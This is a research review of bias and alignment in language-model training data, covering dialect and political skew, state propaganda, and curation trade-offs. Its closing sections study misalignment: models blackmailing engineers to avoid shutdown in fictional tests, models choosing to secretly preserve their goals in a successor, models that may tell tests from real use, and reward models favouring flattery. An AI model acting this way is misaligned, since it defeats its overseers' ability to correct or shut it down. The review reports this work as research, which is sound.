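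Abdullah told Smith (2026), in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, that this bias lies in the probabilities a model gives to words such as "reliable" and "irresponsible", so ordinary tests of its answers will miss it. If a letting agency has a model score thousands of applications, a small difference in probability can decide who ends up near the top of the list, although the bias may do no harm in a single chat if it never shows in the answers.

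The models' internal signals give some idea of why the bias is hard to remove. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave nine post-trained models the same reasoning problems in standard and African American English. A simple classifier using only a model's internal signals could identify the dialect at least 99% of the time. The way models split text into tokens, which breaks words like "buildin'" into more pieces than "building", does not seem to fully explain this. When Yang split all the text into single letters, the classifier was still right at least 86% of the time, and the models' accuracy gap between the dialects did not consistently shrink.

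A model needs to recognise a dialect to reply in it, so recognition alone is not prejudice. The result only means that post-training leaves in place the information a biased judgment would use. Post-training can also add bias of its own. Yang found that reward models gave higher scores to words found only in African American English when the words were presented alone, but often gave lower scores to whole pieces of reasoning in the dialect. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues point out that the people whose preferences train these models are seldom a representative sample.

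The evidence so far favors the view that ordinary post-training changes how a model talks about groups more than how it judges their members, as one would expect if models learn most of their stereotypes early in pretraining. But it doesn't prove that correction after pretraining can only hide a bias. Kondapally and colleagues reduced bias for some traits, and longer or more varied fine-tuning might have done more.

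### Reducing one bias can worsen another

A correction can also affect biases it did not target. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, applied four methods to ten models with one to seven billion parameters. One method instructed the model to avoid a stereotype, two altered its internal signals while it ran, and one edited some of its weights. Each of the 160 runs targeted one kind of stereotype (gender, race, religion or profession), and the team then measured all four kinds.

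The score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only about 33 runs (20.6%). Scores for biases that a run had not targeted got significantly worse in 31.5% of 480 checks. Chand and colleagues think the concepts overlap inside the model. Much English text about religion also concerns ethnicity or the roles of men and women, so a change to one affects the others.

But a worse score does not always mean more bias, because the score also counts whether the model makes sense:

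score = *L* × min(*S*, 100 − *S*) / 50

*L* is the percentage of test items in which the model prefers a meaningful sentence to an irrelevant one, and *S* is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype to its opposite. A model with *L* = 90 and *S* = 60 scores 90 × 40/50 = 72. If a correction reduces bias by lowering *S* to 55 but also lowers *L* to 75, the score falls to 75 × 45/50 = 67.5, so the correction counts as a failure.

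The methods did better when judged by *S* alone. Editing the weights reduced the targeted stereotype in 72.5% of runs, and the other three methods did so in 35% to 45%. The effects on other biases were largest for religion, but the religion part of the test has only 78 items, so changing one answer moves *S* by 1.3 points.

Chand and colleagues changed models after training, so their results don't show that curation has the same side effects. But the results do undermine any claim that a model has become fairer when the only evidence is an improvement in the one bias its developer targeted.

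### What developers should do

The evidence favours removing dangerous facts. The developer should hide passages instead of dropping whole documents where possible, accept some loss of harmless text nearby, and test the result by trying to train the knowledge back in. A model that can search the web needs further safeguards, because it can use what it finds there.

Whether to remove abusive text depends on who will run the model. A company that controls its assistant from pretraining to deployment has reason to try keeping a small share of toxic text, perhaps with labels, and to choose that share by testing the assistant after correction. Ten percent was best for one small model and text from one forum, and there is no reason to expect the same figure elsewhere. A developer who releases a base model for anyone to download should filter more, since many users will never apply the correction.

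If Li and colleagues' results don't hold for larger models, the case for filtering becomes stronger, but that wouldn't justify relying on word lists alone. A developer can use a list to find candidates with little computation, as O'Brien and colleagues did, and then use a classifier that takes context into account to decide what to remove. Stranisci and colleagues recommend publishing how often a filter flags text about each group and consulting the people concerned. Those rates should be calculated over all the text the filter processed.

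Stereotypes need different treatment because a toxicity filter leaves most of them in place. If later training mainly hides them, the developer has to change which words and groups appear together during pretraining, for example by rewriting sentences or adding varied counterexamples. If later training can remove them, fine-tuning is much cheaper, but the developer has to show that the improvement holds on other tasks and has not made another bias worse. In both cases, the tests should include matched texts that never name a group, and side-by-side comparisons if customers will use the model to rank people. Orji advises running such tests before release, in the dialects that the model's users speak.

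## Can training data be politically balanced?

Researchers can estimate political skew in training data, but people disagree about what the corrected data should contain. A developer who finds twice as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones still has to decide whether that is an error. The decision could affect elections. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that about 13% of eligible voters in the United Kingdom may have used chatbots to inform their vote.

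### How far the data leans

The team first posted its paper in September 2025 and has since revised it. It studied three families of open models, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, because their training data is public and doesn't overlap. The team drew a random sample of documents from each corpus, excluding code, mathematics and non-English text. Two language models then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, with "neutral" covering both pages without politics and political pages without a clear side. If only one model labelled a document as left- or right-leaning, the team used that label. If the two models gave opposite leanings, the team used the label from one designated model.

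| Training data | Documents | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left for each right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (Olmo 3, pretraining) | 473,837 | 18,196 | 10,260 | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 (Olmo 3, midtraining) | 188,107 | 5,758 | 3,472 | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2, pretraining) | 194,335 | 6,089 | 2,676 | 2.3 |
| The Pile (Pythia, pretraining) | 174,849 | 7,807 | 3,060 | 2.6 |
| Olmo 3, example answers | 144,927 | 3,289 | 523 | 6.3 |
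| Olmo 3, preferences | 223,736 | 4,205 | 941 | 4.5 |

The post-training data in the last two rows contains less political content than the web text but leans further left. Part of that gap may come from safety training. One common topic in the example answers consists of words such as "harmful", "stereotypes" and "respectful", which suggests replies that decline offensive requests. If the classifier labels such replies as progressive, examples that teach a model to refuse slurs would also make the data lean further left.

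In a test on 2,923 news articles that people had labelled, the classifier found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger than the table shows. But more than nine in ten documents are neutral, and wrongly labelling even a small share of them as left or right could distort the ratio in either direction.

As a second check, the team looked at which news sites the documents came from. Of the documents from sites with a known leaning, between 80% and 86% came from left-leaning sites. This is weaker support than it seems, because 74 of the 94 sites on the list lean left. A corpus with the same number of documents from every site would be 79% left-leaning by this measure.

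### What a correlation over eight issues can show

Ceron and colleagues also tested whether models take the same positions as their data. They used 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, including one that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. Each model responded 30 times to each of 72 versions of every statement. The team then scored each model on the eight policy issues the statements covered, from −1 (always opposed) to 1 (always in favour).

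Another model judged which documents supported or opposed the same eight policies. A corpus's score is the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by their sum. In RefinedWeb, 839 documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it, which gives a score of 622/1,056, or 0.59.

Across seven model-dataset pairs, the average correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.88. That is high, but each correlation is based on only eight data points. Falcon's was also 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98. Pythia's was 0.66, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.93, which includes zero.

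The choice of issues also makes a high correlation likely. The left generally supports four of the policies, such as a larger welfare state, and opposes the other four, such as stricter limits on migration. Any left-leaning corpus will tend to have positive scores on the first four and negative scores on the rest, and so will any left-leaning model. Consider these invented scores:

| | Policies the left supports | Policies the left opposes |
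|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | −0.6, −0.5, −0.4, −0.3 |
| Model | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | −0.3, −0.4, −0.5, −0.6 |

Within each group of issues, the model's political lean is weakest on the issue where the corpus has the strongest lean. Yet across all eight issues, the correlation between the model's lean and the corpus's lean is 0.88, the same as the published average.

The pretraining corpora also resemble one another, with an average correlation of 0.96, so Falcon's positions would probably match Olmo's data almost as well as its own. The results are consistent with models picking up their politics from their data, but they would look much the same if something else made both the models and the data lean left. Ceron and colleagues say they have not shown that changing the data would change the models.

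*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) cites earlier experiments which found that training a model on even a small number of slanted example answers can shift its positions, including on topics the examples don't cover. The lopsided post-training data in the table could therefore matter more than its size suggests.

### The arithmetic of equal counts

A curator can easily equalize the number of left-leaning and right-leaning documents by removing some of the left-leaning ones. In the Dolma 3 sample, this would remove 7,936 documents, which is 44% of the left-leaning documents but less than 2% of the whole sample. In Olmo 3's example answers, it would remove 84% of the left-leaning documents.

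Equal totals don't produce balance on each issue, however. In RefinedWeb, a curator would keep 2,676 of the 6,089 left-leaning documents, or 44%. If the cut falls evenly across issues, three of them change as follows:

| Issue | Left-wing position, before | Left-wing position, after | Right-wing position, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection | 839 | 369 | 217 |
| Law and order | 919 | 404 | 705 |
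| Limits on migration | 280 | 123 | 234 |

The corpus still leans left on the environment and now leans right on crime and migration, where it was closer to even before. A curator could balance each issue separately, but choosing which issues to balance is itself a political decision. Stereotypes and loaded associations in the neutral documents would also remain.

### Equal to what?

Equal numbers of left- and right-leaning documents suit a country with two parties of similar size, but other targets are defensible. One is to match what voters think, which could require a different ratio for each issue and new ratios whenever opinion shifts. The amount of text to cut depends heavily on the target ratio. In the Dolma 3 sample, 64% of the documents with a political lean are left-leaning.

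| Target for the left-leaning share | What the curator drops |
|---|---|
| 40% | 62% of the left-leaning documents |
| 50% | 44% of the left-leaning documents |
| 60% | 15% of the left-leaning documents |
| 70% | 24% of the right-leaning documents |

The political centre also differs between countries. Ceron and colleagues' classifier was designed to detect bias towards Democratic or Republican viewpoints, and its instructions listed support for social programmes as left-leaning. In Britain, where the Conservatives also back a public health service, an article in favour of one would hardly count as left-wing. The instructions gave "estate tax" as a left-leaning term, although that is the legal name of the tax opponents call the "death tax".

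*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* finds that models' ratings of political figures vary with the region a model comes from and the language of the prompt. A developer with users in 50 countries can't put its corpus in the middle of every country's political spectrum at once.

A third target is to represent views in proportion to the evidence for them. An American classifier may label an article as left-leaning because it explains that human activity warms the climate, but dropping the article for balance would make the model less accurate. Evidence can settle how much the planet has warmed, so a curator could reasonably follow it there and still want several views on who should pay to limit the warming, which evidence can't settle.

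Ceron and colleagues ask developers to document what their data contains rather than aim for equal counts of political opinions. They point out that giving every opinion the same chance could mean including defenses of Nazism.

### When a government writes the text

Some political skews result from deliberate efforts to control what people can read. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced one such skew from Chinese newspapers to chatbots. The researchers collected 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus drawn from Common Crawl, for long passages that also appeared in these articles.

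About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that named particular leaders or political institutions, the rate was between 3% and 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a filter that blocked those sites would miss most of the copied text.

To test how such text affects a model, the team continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, which had learned little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news, a second on other state-controlled news with similar topics and dates, and a third on random Chinese web pages. All three then had the same post-training in English. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the first version gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model almost 80% of the time. The other texts had a similar but weaker effect. When the team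 asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the model trained on web pages answered yes, while the one trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the team chose the text. But it doesn't test pretraining from scratch on two different corpora, and nobody outside the companies that build commercial models knows how closely it resembles their training.

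The commercial models behaved as the experiment would predict. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English, with both answers translated into one language. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. When the questions weren't about China, their choices were close to chance. Another test covered 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their language. Where the press was less free, models described the government more favourably in the local language. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but the team repeated several of the tests on the newest models available when the paper came out.

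A curator can object to this material without taking a view on China's policies, because one author supplied thousands of apparently independent articles while censors removed the replies. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) applies this reasoning to Russian. Its developers filtered Russian-language pages on certain topics more strictly because Russian law suppresses one side of the argument, so what gets published doesn't show what Russians would write if they were free to. They believe nobody had filtered training data for state propaganda this way before.

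Judging text by how people produced it avoids some arguments about content, but someone still has to decide which outlets a state controls. The TildeOpen developers cite Latvia's media regulator, which restricts access to Russian state-controlled sites, though a Russian official would presumably draw up a different list.

### Rewriting the corpus

Elon Musk proposed going much further than filtering training data. In a post on 20 June 2025, reported in *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok* (Ngo, 2025), he complained of "far too much garbage" in models trained on uncorrected data. Under his plan, his company xAI would use its Grok model to rewrite the whole body of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors, and then retrain Grok on the result. The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" with Grok* reports that he also asked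 users for "divisive facts" to train on, meaning statements that are politically incorrect but true.

Almost everyone wants errors corrected, but a model would decide what counts as an error, and its judgment comes from the data it is supposed to correct and whatever its developers have taught it since. If the next model trains only on the rewritten text, there is no outside check on the drift from one version to the next.

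Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia, gives some idea of the likely results. It started as a copy of Wikipedia, and Grok then added details and new articles, according to Techdirt's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April. Basically No One Noticed* (2026). Updates have since resumed, as Монахова reports in *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска*. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) also credits it with finding obscure details that Wikipedia lacks.

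*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Posztos, 2026) compares the biographies of 1,614 American politicians on Grokipedia and Wikipedia. For nine in ten Republicans, Grokipedia's version reads as if a more conservative author wrote it. The same is true for only about half of Democrats. Among the 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, the author seems more conservative when the politician is more conservative, and this relationship is about twice as steep on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. Compared with Wikipedia, Grokipedia therefore shifts the biographies of the most liberal politicians to the left and those of the most conservative to the right.

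Posztos concludes that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum rather than favouring a party. But more biographies moved right than left compared with Wikipedia, including nearly all the Republicans' and half the Democrats'. Comparing the two encyclopedias can't show whether this is a new bias or the removal of an old one, because that depends on whether Wikipedia was neutral to begin with. An encyclopedia could also stretch the spectrum while matching Wikipedia's average leaning, by describing each politician more as that politician's supporters would.

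### What the US government asks for

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), an order on the language models that federal agencies buy. It calls diversity, equity and inclusion one of the most destructive ideologies that developers build into AI. Under its two principles, models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they must be neutral and nonpartisan.

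The second principle forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user prompts for them or can readily see them. This wording does not require balanced training data. A developer who simply copies a left-leaning corpus from the web shows no obvious intention to encode such judgments. Dropping 44% of the left-leaning documents to reach a chosen ratio would make the corpus more balanced by one measure, but the choice would be deliberate, and a critic could call it an ideological judgment.

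In December, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) told agencies to write the principles into new contracts and to update their purchasing rules by 11 March 2026. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, documents describing the model, instructions for users, and a way to report biased answers. An agency may also ask how a vendor trained the model, what standing instructions the model runs with, and how it scored on tests of bias. Vendors that refuse to correct violations can lose the contract. The guidance sets no ratio for data and no passing score for tests. It exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless the government extends it.

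Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) observes that the guidance reads like ordinary rules for high-risk contracts and uses the word "woke" only in the order's title. Hickok (2026) objects that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and applies too little scrutiny to existing contracts. Self-evaluation is a weakness because choosing the test lets a vendor decide what counts as neutral.

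### Testing answers for even-handedness

In late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in their models' responses. At the time, according to Fortune (2025), the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI". Neither company reported the political make-up of its training data.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, each asked from five positions ranging from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. A model graded the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults:

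- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying it
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing without good reason.

GPT-5's bias score was about 30% lower than those of earlier models, the worst of which scored 0.138. Even the answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero. The models gave more biased answers to angry liberal questions than to angry conservative ones. That could reflect a political lean in the models, but the two sets of questions aren't exact counterparts, so some may be more loaded than others.

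Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests, such as requests for essays defending each party's health policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each model put equal effort into both responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

GPT-5 did well on OpenAI's own test but came fifth out of six on one run by its competitor Anthropic. In Anthropic's test, Claude had standing instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 had none. Anthropic reports that such instructions can make a substantial difference, so a company can change its model's score without changing the training data. The choice of grader seems to have mattered less, since GPT-5, when used as a grader, agreed with Claude's verdicts on even-handedness 92% of the time.

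Both tests concentrate on American politics, and Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias. A symmetrical score also does not measure accuracy, since a model would pass if it wrote equally persuasive essays for a well-supported claim and a false one.

### Neutral, impossible or near enough

The case for neutrality holds whatever a person's politics. People can reasonably disagree about political questions, and a developer has no special knowledge of who is right. A chatbot that argues better for one side makes it harder for users to form their own judgment, and it does this across many private conversations where no opponent can reply. Labelling the bias may not be enough. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) report in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that people's decisions can shift even when they know a model is biased.

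Fisher and colleagues argue that true neutrality can't exist. The moderate position between left and right is also a political view. Staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, which some people reject. Nobody could confirm that a developer had achieved neutrality, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and intentions are hidden. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) draws on John Rawls to distinguish between neutral procedures, aims and effects, which no institution can achieve together. Rawls considered neutral effects impossible. Even a model that explains every party's platform equally well will help some parties more than others.

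These arguments rule out perfect neutrality, but they don't make all models equally partisan. Fisher and colleagues accept this and borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that neutrality is a matter of degree. They propose eight ways to approximate it, each with a cost:

| Method | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Refuse the question | The user gets no help |
| Give related facts without answering | The facts chosen may still favour a side |
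| Present all reasonable views | Someone must decide which are reasonable |
| Answer and label the bias | The biased answer can still persuade |
| Treat all users and topics alike | The answer can't fit the user's needs |
| Match each user's own leaning | Users may hear only what they already believe |
| Publish the model's overall leaning | The leaning remains |
| Rely on many models with different leanings | Users may not know how the models differ |

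None of the eight requires balanced training data, but some are easy to overdo. When Fisher and colleagues asked models about rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, they wanted direct answers, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints 68.8% of the time and avoided the question another 16.7%. Deciding which questions deserve a direct answer is also a judgment, and a government that rejects some of those rights would choose different questions. Chinese law already treats political questions differently by requiring companies to restrict politically sensitive content (*Political censorship in large language models originating from China*).

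The middle view is the most convincing of the three, provided developers say which kind of neutrality they are approximating. Equal effort for opposing requests is a reasonable default for a general assistant because people on both sides can check it and it doesn't require an agreed ratio of documents. On factual questions, evidence should take priority over equal effort. A model that gives equal effort to direct political requests can still be slanted in tasks that never mention politics, such as summarising a news story or choosing facts for a biography.

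Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that would list a model's leanings by issue and country, along with facts about its training data and the people who rated its answers. For the training data, a useful label would give the classifier's counts for each issue and the exact instructions it followed, so that someone who doesn't think "estate tax" is a left-wing term could redo the count.

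## Are alignment failures a data problem?

A language model trained on balanced, accurately labeled text can still do something nobody intended, such as blackmailing an engineer who is about to switch it off. Alignment is the degree to which a model pursues what its developers and users intend, including in situations its training did not cover. People disagree about whose values should count, but a model can fail even when everyone agrees on what it should do. People also disagree about how many of these failures a curator could prevent.

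### Data that fits more than one goal

Better data may not prevent alignment failures, mainly because any set of examples fits more than one goal. Suppose a model trains on 10,000 conversations in which the honest answer is also the one that pleases the user. A model that aims to be honest and a model that aims to please will answer all of them alike, so the data does not favour either goal, and adding another 100,000 conversations of the same kind would not change that. The two models will differ only when the truth is unwelcome.

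Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with a simple video game called CoinRun. They trained an agent, a program that plays the game, using reinforcement learning: the agent tries out actions, and training makes the ones that lead to reward more likely. The agent starts at the left of each level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns ten points for reaching a coin, which is the only way to earn points. During training, the coin was always at the right end.

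The team then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had apparently learned to move right, which had always led to the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation: in a new situation, the agent keeps its skills but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. The team thinks this could be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can do more damage than one that gets stuck.

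The game generates a new layout for each training level, so the agent had practised on many arrangements of obstacles, and only the coin's position stayed the same.

When the team placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it, and higher percentages helped further. To see how so few levels can matter, suppose an agent that ignores the coin still bumps into a randomly placed one 40% of the time. It then averages 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 4 = 9.88 points per level, while an agent that looks for the coin averages 10. This small difference consistently favours the intended goal, whereas without the random levels there is no difference, however long the agent trains.

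Randomizing the coin's position over part of the level can be enough. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that, in a replication, agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level could also find coins elsewhere.

Changing the data therefore fixed the flaw, but only because someone knew that the coin's position was the problem. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When the team then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it usually went for the gem (89% of 102 attempts). Nothing in the training data favoured colour over shape. A curator who wanted to rule out every unintended goal would have to think of colour, shape, position and anything else that happened to coincide with the reward.

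The unintended goal can also be a means to the intended one. In a third game, the agent earned points only for opening chests, which used up keys. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was always worthwhile. When the team made keys plentiful, the agent often gathered all of them before opening the remaining chests, although this earned nothing extra. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn such goals when they are simpler than the intended goal or bring more frequent rewards. A goal's simplicity depends on the model and the training method as well as the data.

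### Situations that developers cannot put in the data

Developers could easily move the coin, but they can't create every situation a model will face. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built language models to show what could go wrong. They put the label A or B before each ordinary multiple-choice question, then fine-tuned a small model on answers from two invented characters. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the opposite. The resulting model answered as each character about half the time.

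Next, the team used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers. On these questions, the average reward is

(share of answers as Alice × Alice's accuracy) + (share of answers as Bob × Bob's accuracy)

Bob always refuses here, so his accuracy is zero, and the model could raise its average accuracy fastest by answering as Alice more often. It soon did so every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A, but fell from 40% to zero on the same questions labelled B. A developer who tested only on A would have missed the drop.

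In another version, the labels were years from 2024 to 2027. Training on questions labeled 2025 improved the answers for that year but not for 2026 or 2027. Further training on 2026 did not help with 2027. A developer could correct such a model for every past year and still not know how it would behave in the next one.

The team trained these models to fail, so the experiment doesn't show how often such failures arise without that training. It does show that a model can do well in training and still fail elsewhere, even on identical tasks. Barzdukas and colleagues also cite extensive evidence that leading models can tell artificial tests from real use. That difference could have the same effect as the labels in the experiment.

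### Rewards that favour the wrong thing

Training can also go wrong when the reward poorly reflects what people want. In post-training, the reward often comes from a reward model trained on raters' choices. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models favor the same features as people. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) and leave the rest much the same. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers.

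Across the five features, the reward models' choices differed from those of the majority of human judges 39.4% of the time. For jargon and vagueness, they differed on more than half of the pairs. People slightly disliked the exaggerated features that a strong reward model favored. The average correlation between having more of a feature and winning the comparison was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for that model.

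Part of the cause was in the data. The team examined 2,500 of the comparisons used to train the reward models. When only one of two answers contained jargon, raters had preferred the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. Jargon may go with expertise in ordinary answers, so a reward model can learn to reward technical words even where they add nothing. When only one answer contained a list, raters had preferred that answer 65.5% of the time. But people in the experiment also liked lists, and the reward models' preferences differed from theirs on only about 15% of those pairs.

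To correct the models, the team fine-tuned them on extra pairs in which the exaggerated answer was the wrong choice. The gap between how often models and people preferred the exaggerated answer fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, but the share of pairs on which they disagreed fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%. The two measures can differ because a model and a group of people may each choose the vaguer answer half the time, but in different pairs.

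Like moving the coin, the correction separates two things that used to go together. It has the same limitation, because the team had to name the five features first. It also relies on people recognizing better answers. The reward models chose flattering answers about as often as the human judges did, and if raters like flattery, training on more of their ratings will teach a model to flatter.

### What models learn from text about AI

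When training examples leave a choice open, one possible influence on the model's behavior is what it learned in pretraining about how AI systems behave. The web contains a great deal of science fiction about murderous computers, along with research papers about models that deceive their developers. A model that has learned to predict this text may behave like the AIs it describes, a possibility researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment.

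In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. They varied only the text about AI. For one model, they removed most discussion of AI and negative stories about intelligent machines, about 9% of the pretraining documents, and repeated other documents to fill the gap. For two other models, they kept all the web text and added about 1% more in synthetic documents, in which AIs either behaved well or misbehaved in high-stakes situations.

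The team then gave the models questions with two options. In one question, a model has to design its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly preserve the model's own goals. The table shows how often each base model picked the misaligned option.

| Pretraining text | Questions with matching synthetic documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| All web text | 45% | 40% |
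| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Text about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Text about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The first column partly measures how well the models learned specific answers. For each of its 2,671 questions, the team generated an average of more than 2,800 documents about an AI that made the right choice in a similar situation. The 1,503 held-out questions are a better test because they came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The good examples helped just as much on these questions, and the bad ones made no difference.

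All the models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time on the first set of questions, compared with 9% for the model that had learned from good examples. The good examples also didn't have to be included from the start. Adding them only in the last 1% of base-model training led to a misalignment rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they were included throughout.

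Even the model given extra text about misbehaving AI behaved better than the ordinary model after post-training, though not as well as the one given good examples. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to correct if a model has learned to represent it clearly, as in the experiments with toxic text. Both kinds of synthetic document also discussed the action that the AI decided against, so some of the benefit may come from learning that there is a choice to make. That would help explain why adding good examples worked so much better than removing text about AI.

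Each training run took about 20,000 hours of processor time, so there was only one per condition, and nobody knows how much the results would vary by chance. The models are also far smaller than today's leading ones. Models trained on the good examples scored two to four percentage points lower on general benchmarks. The test is a bigger problem, because a model that picks the right option from two may still behave badly during a long task with real tools. The good examples also did not protect models from the effects of later fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data.

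### Blackmail and gaps in safety training

In 2025, Anthropic reported a more serious failure in models that people use. In fictional tests, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for this behaviour in Claude 4. Safety training might have rewarded it by accident, it might have spread from training on other tasks, or safety training might have left a gap that the model filled with expectations from pretraining.

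Researchers concluded that a gap in Claude's safety training was largely responsible for its misbehavior in tests. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary chat, whereas in the tests the model worked by itself with tools such as email. Claude also misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that it was partly drawing on general expectations about AI characters.

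Adding examples of the missing situation, the obvious remedy, helped surprisingly little. The team fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios much like the tests, in which the assistant always resisted temptation. Training worked far better when the assistant also explained its values in the examples, or when the examples showed it giving good advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma.

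| Added training examples | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour in three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with good reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with good reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice examples looked the least like the tests and needed the least text, and the model trained on them also did best on a broader assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios resembling the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail. But it misbehaved much more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios. Training on scenarios like the tests had nearly eliminated the blackmail without fixing the underlying problem, which became harder to find.

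In a separate experiment, the team trained a base model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about admirable AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The improvement from such documents lasted through further reinforcement learning. These results support Tice and colleagues' view that text about AI affects how a model behaves. They also extend the evidence from two-option questions to tasks with tools, although the tasks were still fictional.

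### How little data can undo the lesson

Other attempts to align models with documents have been less successful. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading ships. Some models trained on 190 million tokens about a charter with rules for which crew should get each job. Others trained on documents about dispatchers who always chose the cheapest crew. All the models then trained on 8,192 example decisions in which the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest.

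Like the coin at the end of the level, these examples fitted either goal, so the documents determined which one the model learned. When the team later made the two goals conflict, a model with about 110 billion parameters followed the charter 90% of the time if it had trained on the charter, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time if it had trained on documents about saving money. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models could learn different values from identical fine-tuning, depending on the documents they had trained on beforehand.

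Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with decisions in which the dispatcher broke the charter to save money. The model then followed the charter 13% of the time, down from 90%. In conversation, it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only asked the model about its principles would have missed the change.

The documents also gave limited help with rules that the examples left out. In one experiment, the example decisions demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses. Training on the whole charter raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model, but only from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. When the team used reinforcement learning instead of example answers, some models quoted the charter in their reasoning but still chose the cheapest crew.

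Most of these results come from one training run per condition in an artificial setting, and AI companies may have better methods. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* was also discouraging. According to Baines and colleagues' summary, the effects of the midtraining tended to disappear when models learned to reason, and there was no clear improvement in more realistic chats and tasks.

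In both experiments, 2% of the data changed which goal the system learned because the other 98% didn't distinguish between the possible goals. A few CoinRun levels corrected the agent's goal, and a few dispatching decisions spoiled the model's. A curator who counts examples would consider 2% negligible even when it can be decisive.

### Narrow lessons with broad effects

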